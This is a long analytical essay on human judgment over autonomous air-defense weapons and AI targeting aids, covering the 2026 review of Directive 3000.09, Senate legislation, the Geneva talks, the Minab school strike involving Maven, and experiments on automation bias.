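On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary, in national security memorandum NSPM-11, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security connects the wider debate to a February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. CSIS welcomes the annual review because AI changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that the Pentagon would move too fast and that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

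The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pushed to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners want it to be operating by October 2027 and to have some of the powers of an armed service. The current directive makes the services, the special operations command and the heads of defense agencies responsible for certifying that operators have trained properly. If the new command starts training its own operators, a revised directive will need to specify who certifies them.

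Hegseth has also tried to speed up defenses against drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use these defenses as a "risk of inaction." A supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base could qualify for the same exemption as Patriot, so it might never receive the senior review. If officials must record only the risk of holding back, they will have a reason to approve a weapon that sometimes mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone, although drones threaten bases and slow approvals can also do harm.

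### What the Senate would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill on 10 June. The draft would turn the human-judgment standard and the 2023 review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators supervise and intervene, include a way to return to manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar the military from using the technology to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

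The draft specifies what the equipment must make possible but, as NOTUS points out, it still does not describe the human judgment itself. Patriot already allowed supervision and intervention in 2003. The record of how the system selected a target would have been more useful, at least after the F/A-18 shootdown, because investigators still disagree about whether the radar had picked up a real aircraft.

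The committee drew on several bills. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility," which it applies to commanders and operators, also appears in the title of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons more closely. A bill on Coons's website (U.S. Senate, 2026) is an attempt to define the levels of judgment. Level 1 is for autonomous weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose a moderate to high risk. This is a sensible way to decide which weapons need the most scrutiny, but the levels are based on danger rather than judgment. Patriot would clearly be in Level 2, but placing it there would not help its crew know when to doubt a label. The sorting requirement applies to AI capabilities as well as autonomous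 weapons, so it could cover some targeting aids that the directive leaves out.

The committee proposes a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be its most useful proposal for anyone studying these accidents, because militaries seldom publish such information. The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

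Congress had not passed a final version of the bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. The House and Senate still had to agree on a text, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

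## Has air defense already made human control nominal?

Congress is debating how to write human judgment into law, but international relations researchers Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that militaries settled much of the question long ago, without a debate. They claim that people still sit at the consoles of air-defense weapons but that, in some engagements, their control has become nominal. The report accompanies their catalogue of 28 air-defense systems.

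One standard for judging air defense is *meaningful human control*, which the campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013. Someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not meet this standard.

Advocates of human control usually judge it by three things: limits on what the weapon can attack, limits on where and for how long it operates, and what the operator knows and can do during an attack. Air defenses generally have tight limits on targets, place and time. Bode and Watts think that the operator's knowledge and ability to act matter most, because they concern the attack under way, and that air defense fails in this respect.

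### What the catalogue records

The catalogue covers eleven close-in weapons (which protect a ship or base at the last moment), eleven area defenses such as Patriot, and six defenses against ballistic missiles. It records each system's history and upgrades. As rough indicators of the pressure on operators, it also records how quickly each system in automatic mode can go from detecting a target to engaging it, and how many targets it can handle at once.

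Watts and Bode list a response time of five to six seconds for Goalkeeper, a Dutch-built naval gun that can reportedly track 30 targets. France's Crotale missile responds in six seconds and tracks eight targets. Russia's long-range S-400 reportedly responds in nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets.

Many such figures come from manufacturers or the trade press, and defense companies tend to exaggerate their systems' autonomy to customers and play it down at the United Nations. The catalogue also can't show how often crews use the automatic modes, because their rules of engagement are mostly secret.

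A system's response time is the fastest the machine can react, and a person may have much longer than that to act. For a close-in gun such as Goalkeeper, the two times are nearly the same. Goalkeeper's range is about two kilometers, and a missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in under seven seconds. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

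### How operators lose control without leaving the console

From the catalogue and a set of accidents, Bode and Watts infer that automation has taken three things from operators.

Operators lose understanding because they watch a process they no longer perform. Patriot's battle-management software has more than 3.5 million lines of code, and the Army did not tell its crews about known faults. Operators also lose time because designers built the systems to react faster than people can. Without understanding or time, they have little basis for rejecting what the computer proposes, so they lose real choice as well.

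Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed, an operator's approval becomes a veto with a time limit. That overstates the case, because an operator who freezes prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode but permits it in automatic mode. But if operators approve everything by habit, the difference disappears in practice, which was Hawley's complaint about poorly trained Patriot crews.

They also describe a steady trend in which each software upgrade leaves the operator with less to do, but their own catalogue contains exceptions. An upgrade to Finland's Crotale added a thermal camera, and a Thales sales manager said it could distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which radar could not. Goalkeeper's upgrade made the gun faster but also reportedly changed the display so operators could track and engage fast boats by hand. To establish a trend, someone would have to count the upgrades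 that gave operators more control as well as those that took it away.

Besides the Iran Air and Patriot shootdowns, Bode and Watts study the loss of two more airliners. In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile, fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine, destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and killed 298 people. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it. In January 2020 an Iranian crew using a Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. Iran had just attacked bases housing American troops and expected cruise missiles in return. According to the Iranian commander, the operator tried to ask for permission but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

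Nobody has established publicly which mode either crew was using. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the automatic criteria would not have matched it. If so, a person made the identification. Both crews evidently knew too little about what they were shooting at, but an isolated crew with a simpler launcher would have had the same problem, so these cases are weak evidence that automation caused it.

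### How a habit becomes a standard

In international relations, a *norm* is a shared understanding of what is appropriate. States can create one by treaty, or by doing something for decades without anyone objecting. Bode and Watts argue that air defense has created a norm in the second way. By one estimate, 89 states operate air defense systems. Militaries buy them, upgrade them and train people to supervise them, and after an accident they usually blame an operator. Through this routine, governments come to regard giving a person a few seconds to object as sufficient control. If a treaty later required "meaningful" control, they could say they already had it.

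In a 2014 parliamentary answer, the British government named Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships, as an exception to the practice of having people acquire targets, but stressed that a person still had to authorize its use. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control." It reasoned that they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human override.

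The campaign may have judged that a gun shooting at missiles endangers few people. It may also have wanted a treaty that states could sign without giving up defenses they already owned. It could have had either reason without believing that six seconds is enough time for judgment.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the U.S. Army told Patriot crews to engage aircraft manually but still allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles. Directive 3000.09 makes part of the norm explicit by exempting this kind of defense from senior review. The evidence better supports a narrow norm, that automatic fire is acceptable against fast munitions, than a general acceptance of meaningless control.

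### What meaningful control would take

Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators have:

- a working understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses;
- enough understanding of the situation around them;
- the ability to question the system's choice, for example by checking it against outside intelligence;
- the power to abort the attack.

The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado could have aborted the shot, but it had no data link and no warning that the missile criteria were too broad. Bode and Watts's conditions fit this case well. They are much harder to apply to Goalkeeper, because nobody can check outside intelligence in six seconds. Bode and Watts call the conditions "hard boundaries", which taken literally would seem to forbid a close-in gun's automatic mode, but they do not say directly whether navies should give it up.

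### Judgment before the battle

Defenders of these weapons reply that it makes little sense to look for human control only in the last six seconds, because people exercise judgment earlier. Engineers decide what counts as a threat, testers look for errors, commanders choose where to put the battery, and a crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode. Bode and Watts themselves cite work by Merel Ekelhof that describes the use of force as the end of a long chain of decisions.

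People also die when crews respond too slowly. According to Bode and Watts, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had observed an Iraqi jet for an hour in 1987, and the captain decided not to engage. Two missiles from the jet killed 37 sailors. In a saturation attack, each extra check may let a missile through.

Waiting is worthwhile when it saves more lives than it loses. Suppose a ten-second pause would expose half of all false missile labels but let 5 percent of real missiles through, each killing ten people. If *p* is the chance that the label is false and *n* is the number of people on the misidentified aircraft, waiting saves *p* × 0.5 × *n* lives on average and loses (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 10. All these numbers are invented, including the false-label rates below, which come from the earlier example of Patriot in Iraq with either nine or 900 real missiles.

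| Real missiles | Chance the label is false | People on the aircraft | Lives saved by waiting, per label | Lives lost by waiting, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 31% | 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 0.5% | 2 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 31% | 290 | 45 | 0.35 |
| 900 | 0.5% | 290 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Against a mass attack with only military jets nearby, waiting loses about a hundred times as many lives as it saves. If the aircraft that might be misidentified is a full airliner, waiting is better even during a mass attack. A commander who knows the airspace could work this out before a battle, but a gunner with six seconds to decide could not. This supports the defenders' view that much of the judgment belongs in the choice of mode.

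But early judgment helps only if it fits the battle that follows. The engineers who wrote Patriot's missile criteria exercised judgment, but it was wrong for Iraq. A person who switches the system on has to know what the engineers assumed and whether those assumptions still hold. Bode and Watts's demand that operators understand the system's weaknesses therefore also applies to the commander who chooses the mode.

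The Tornado case also counts against their claim that the operator's role is decisive, because other people could have tightened the criteria or moved the air routes before the crew came on duty.

### What accidents can't show

Bode and Watts chose the accidents they studied partly because prominent cases offer the most information about what operators did. They consider the problems they found representative of similar incidents, but the two other incidents they name are also airliner shootdowns. A Soviet fighter pilot shot down one of the airliners, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, in 1983, so that case shows little about what happens at the console of an automated missile battery.

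The accident record alone can't show how well human control works, because it includes only the mistaken shootdowns that crews failed to prevent. If crews received 100 false labels and caught 95 of them, the public would hear about five shootdowns. The public would hear about the same number if crews received only five false labels and caught none.

This problem also weakens the defenders' case. Patriot crews engaged nine real ballistic missiles in 2003, but a crew that approves every label the machine assigns will also do well whenever the labels are right. Successful interceptions are therefore much better evidence about the machine than about the crew supervising it.

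The catalogue depends less on accidents. Bode and Watts included Aegis, Buk and Tor partly because those systems had shot down airliners, but they included Phalanx and Iron Dome because others considered them unproblematic. The catalogue mostly records what the machines can do, though, and lacks evidence of how crews ordinarily behave, especially how often they reject a false label.

When a close-in gun is in automatic mode, human control at the moment of firing is nominal because the operator has almost no time to intervene, and defenders of these weapons needn't deny it. For Patriot and Aegis used against aircraft, the accidents show that human control can become nominal, but not that it usually is.

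### The argument in Geneva

Bode and Watts addressed their recommendations to the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its working phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control," combined the American term, "judgment," with the campaigners' term, "control," without settling what either required. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a debate over the phrase's meaning in September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* says some participants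 later wanted the text to emphasize that people must always retain judgment and control.

The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this definition in automatic mode, but they differ from many weapons in the debate. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. An air-defense crew at least knows what it is protecting and which part of the sky it is watching.

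The experts agreed on a non-binding final text overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version omits references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development.

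Those cuts are a problem for both sides of the air-defense argument. An operator can't understand an unpredictable system well enough to meet Bode and Watts's conditions. If people exercise much of their control when they design a weapon, a text about control should also cover design.

In a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegate says that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The passage doesn't mention air defense, but this reading is close to the defenders' position. It would also let a government treat its current practice as sufficient, which is the outcome Bode and Watts feared.

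By September, 76 states, including a majority of CCW members (70), supported negotiating a binding agreement. Before the review conference of 16–20 November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed such negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favored binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

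The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

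The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A predictable defense against missiles would presumably remain legal. Patriot would be a harder case because it also fires at crewed aircraft, and the experts would have to decide whether aiming at an aircraft counts as targeting its crew.

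## Are AI targeting aids the same kind of problem?

The Geneva talks were about weapons that can attack without a further human decision. AI targeting aids leave that decision to a person, usually at a headquarters far from the target. A Patriot crew has to judge one fast-moving object that may be about to kill them, whereas a targeting staff reviews a long list of buildings or people, many of which will still be there tomorrow. The extra time should make human review work better, but on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school that the U.S. military's targeting database listed as a naval facility.

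### What Maven Smart System does

The main American targeting aid is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven also picked the unit best placed to strike each target in Iran, as Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports.

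In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, and warn that criticism of one type doesn't always apply to another. The two can fail separately. For example, Maven identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. That is a serious weakness in a search for camouflaged launchers, but it matters much less for a building whose location the military has known for decades.

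Maven also uses Anthropic's language model, Claude, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a tool that scans and summarizes documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

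That last figure may be a mix-up. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. None of these accounts separates the targets that software proposed from those already on American lists. A language model can also produce fluent but false statements, but no public evidence links such an error to the school strike.

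### Lavender and The Gospel

Israel's military has used two targeting aids in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, summarizes the dispute over them, although it wrongly lists the Gospel and Habsora as separate systems.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the military relied heavily on Lavender, that the system listed as many as 37,000 people with an error rate of about 10 percent, and that approvals took about 20 seconds. The Guardian published the same officers' accounts, so its report does not independently confirm them.

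The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources." It said its systems helped analysts and did not replace them, and it called the published figures "baseless in fact."

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders exercised much of the human judgment when they set that level, just as an Aegis crew does when it chooses the speed and altitude at which a doctrine will apply. This doesn't settle how long officers spent on each name, because an army can set a threshold and still hurry the approvals.

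If the disputed figures are right, the army chose to keep the reviews short. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a week's work for five people. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or a week's work for roughly 154 people, and a large army could presumably find that many. At a 10 percent error rate, the list would have wrongly included 3,700 people.

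### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes boys and girls attending in separate rooms, though many reports call it a girls' school. The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website.

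Teachers had begun calling parents to fetch their children when the missiles hit. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168.

Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. In late June, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

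Investigators sent their findings to U.S. Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that the defense secretary's advisers wanted to delay publication until after the elections. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report, so the public knows its findings only through unnamed officials.

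These officials describe an old mistake in the military's records. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone correcting the database, and that the replacement database is years late.

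The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and children's play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Catching the error required someone to look at such a picture and ask whether the old label still fit, as the analyst apparently did.

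### Was it the people or the software?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked it. Former officers who spoke to Albergotti that month blamed people, specifically the many analysts who build target lists before a war. They thought the compound had probably already been on one of Central Command's lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a web search or a closer look at the imagery could have revealed the school.

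The officials' later account is more critical of how AI was used. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

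Both accounts can be true. People left a mistake in the database, and other people trusted the software to catch it. That misplaced trust was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

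Palantir's defense is reasonable if Central Command knew that Maven did not check for stale intelligence. If nobody had made that clear to its users, the company and the military would share responsibility for the misunderstanding. Wood and colleagues describe another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that the company says can send automatic alerts when data meet rules the user has set. A lack of alerts from such a tool is reassuring only if someone has written a rule for the problem in question.

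Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. These strikes show that the military could make terrible targeting mistakes before it used AI on this scale, but not whether AI has made such mistakes more or less likely.

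### How the two jobs differ

| Feature | Air-defense crew | Staff reviewing a target list |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Seconds or minutes | Seconds to days |
| Number of decisions | 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war | More than 1,000 targets hit in Iran in one day |
| Data | Live radar and IFF | Records, images and reports, some of them years old |
| Target | A missile or an aircraft | A building, a vehicle or a person |
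| Independent check | Data link, radio or another sensor, if working | Fresh images, maps, web searches, other analysts |
| When an error shows | Usually soon after the shot | Sometimes years before the strike, sometimes never |

An incoming missile limits how long an air-defense crew can think, whereas commanders mostly decide how long a staff can spend assessing a fixed target such as a building. Moving targets are an exception. A scenario in The Cove gives an Australian officer 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about the same amount of time.

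Making a large number of targeting decisions can be dangerous even if reviewers are good at their job. Suppose one target record in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong ones. (Both rates are invented.) A list of 100 targets would then produce 0.1 mistaken strikes on average, and a list of 1,000 would produce one. Reviewers would also see an average of 99 correct records for every wrong one, which makes it hard to stay suspicious.

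*Age and source of the data.* Patriot's radar measured the Tornado's position in real time, and the mistake came from the criteria the computer applied. In Minab, the building's location was correct, but the description of its use was out of date. A high confidence score doesn't help here unless it accounts for the age of the evidence. The Cove proposes that operators announce the source of the data along with the score, which would help if they also gave the date.

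A radar can measure an object's speed and height, but no sensor directly measures whether a man belongs to an armed group. Analysts infer that from evidence such as his contacts and movements, and they may be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate. The risks of waiting also differ. An air-defense crew that waits may let a real missile through, whereas a staff that postpones a strike on a fixed building may lose surprise but usually puts nobody in immediate danger.

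The staff planning the Iran strikes had more ways to check their information independently than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, which had no data link and little to compare with its own screen. The staff could have used a search engine. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school even in Iranian business listings. But several people who read the same database entry are not checking it independently, just as the two Patriot batteries were not independent checks on each other in the F/A-18 case.

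Albergotti also describes a weakness in the review procedure. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, a reviewer who noticed something odd would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The reviewer therefore had to suspect a change before using the tool best at finding changes. Running the comparison on every target would remove that problem but produce more false alarms to sort through.

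*Visibility.* The Tornado was mislabeled for about a minute, and its loss exposed the mistake. The Minab record stayed wrong for years, so the military had many chances to correct it. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, but the public has waited far longer. Mistakes about people can be even harder to find. If an army kills a man whom software wrongly marked as a militant, it may record him as a dead militant, with no missing aircraft to prompt an inquiry.

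### Does the extra time make review work?

The case for human review is strongest for fixed targets, because a staff has time to consult lawyers, order new images and give an analyst an afternoon to examine one building. The military also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, although it remains unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

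Software could also support this kind of review. Some targeting experts want it to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, who would then see evidence against the target as well as for it. Such a check might well have stopped the Minab strike, because the information was public and nobody had to act within a minute.

The case against is that commanders may spend the saved time on more targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If each person worked 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, 2,000 people could spend 24 hours of staff time on each target, while 20 people could spend about 14 minutes.

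This calculation exaggerates the loss, since many of the 2,000 were presumably gathering and moving information that Maven now handles, and staff prepared many of the Iran targets long before the war. Fourteen minutes is enough time to look up a building on a map, but it leaves little time to get a second opinion or a fresh satellite image, and a reviewer who finds one doubtful target falls behind on the rest.

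The Iran campaign partly supports this argument. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalizing targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not strike. These choices could have caused the same mistake with slower software, though without Maven the military might not have attempted so many strikes in one day.

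Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that training, testing and the organization around the person matter more. She points out that Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch better than they do. The example works for launches because the computer can measure nearly everything it needs. But a targeting aid that works from an old database entry can't tell that a base has become a school. A person with time and other sources can still help catch that kind of mistake.

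I find the case for review more convincing for fixed targets, provided commanders limit the number of targets to what the staff can properly check. For moving targets with a 90-second limit, review has most of the weaknesses it has in air defense.

### What recurs from air defense

The closest match is USS Gettysburg, whose crew believed that the ship's IFF and data link were working when they were not. By the officials' account, staff at Central Command believed that Maven would warn them about old intelligence. In both cases, people treated the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

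Labels also stayed in use after the conditions that had made them sensible changed. Patriot's missile criteria were too broad for the war in Iraq, and the label on the Minab building was right only while the building belonged to the base. The Patriot crew, and apparently the targeting staff, saw nothing on the screen indicating that the label was doubtful.

In several of these cases, the information that might have prevented the deaths already existed. Testers knew that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Aegis had recorded the Iranian airliner's climb, but the correct altitude never reached the captain of Vincennes. An analyst had noticed the changes in Minab, but the people who chose the targets never received the analyst's note.

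## Do soldiers over-rely on AI advice in experiments?

Officials blamed the Minab strike partly on staff who trusted Maven too much, and Hawley said much the same about the Patriot crews of 2003. Accident reports can't show how often people reject bad advice, but researchers can measure this in experiments because they decide which advice is wrong. The few teams that have tested military participants mostly found less deference to AI than the accidents would suggest.

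### Two rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. Two rates describe how well someone copes:

- *Over-reliance* (O) is the chance that a person accepts the advice when it is wrong: wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice received.
- *Under-reliance* (U) is the chance that a person rejects the advice when it is right: right advice rejected ÷ all right advice received.

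Automation bias raises O. *Algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, raises U. Neither rate is very informative without the other, since a crew that rejected every label would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

Suppose a crew sees 100 missile labels, of which 20 are wrong. After an accident, its instructors teach it to be more suspicious. (These numbers are invented.)

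| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 20% |
| Right labels rejected, out of 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 20 |

This training would look like a great success in an evaluation that measured only over-reliance, but the crew now makes more mistakes. If *w* is the share of labels that are wrong, the share of decisions that are mistaken is *w*O + (1 − *w*)U. With the rates in the table, the training reduces mistakes only if more than a third of the labels are wrong. In the earlier example of Patriot in Iraq, 31 percent were wrong, so the training would have made little difference to the total. In the version with 900 real missiles, it would have almost quadrupled the crew's mistakes. The formula also counts both kinds of mistake equally, which no commander would do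 if one kind meant shooting down an airliner.

### The nine-country baseline

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite the 2003 Patriot accidents as one reason to study how people use AI advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In China and Russia they sampled only city dwellers.

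Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, they usually received advice and could keep or change their answer.

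The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The researchers also varied at random whether the advice was right, and in some rounds they gave none.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would overrate it, and those who knew a lot would fall in between. They combined scores for each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top.

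Participants who were better at the task switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

The curve shows how often people switched answers, but switching from a wrong answer to a right one is not over-reliance. The fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice or that they ignored more good advice. The appendix partly answers this for people who did badly during practice. When they switched between a right and a wrong answer, in either direction, the switch was an improvement about half the time among those with little AI background and nearly 70 percent of the time among those with the most. Knowledge of AI apparently helped these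 people choose which advice to take, but these percentages leave out everyone who kept their first answer, so they can't be used to calculate O or U.

The estimates for experts also come from few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI with full marks. The rise and fall in reliance appears in the raw averages as well as in the statistical model, so it is probably real, but the size of the drop among experts is uncertain.

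### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

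The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public group did so in 9.0 percent. Those figures understate over-reliance because they include rounds when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI.

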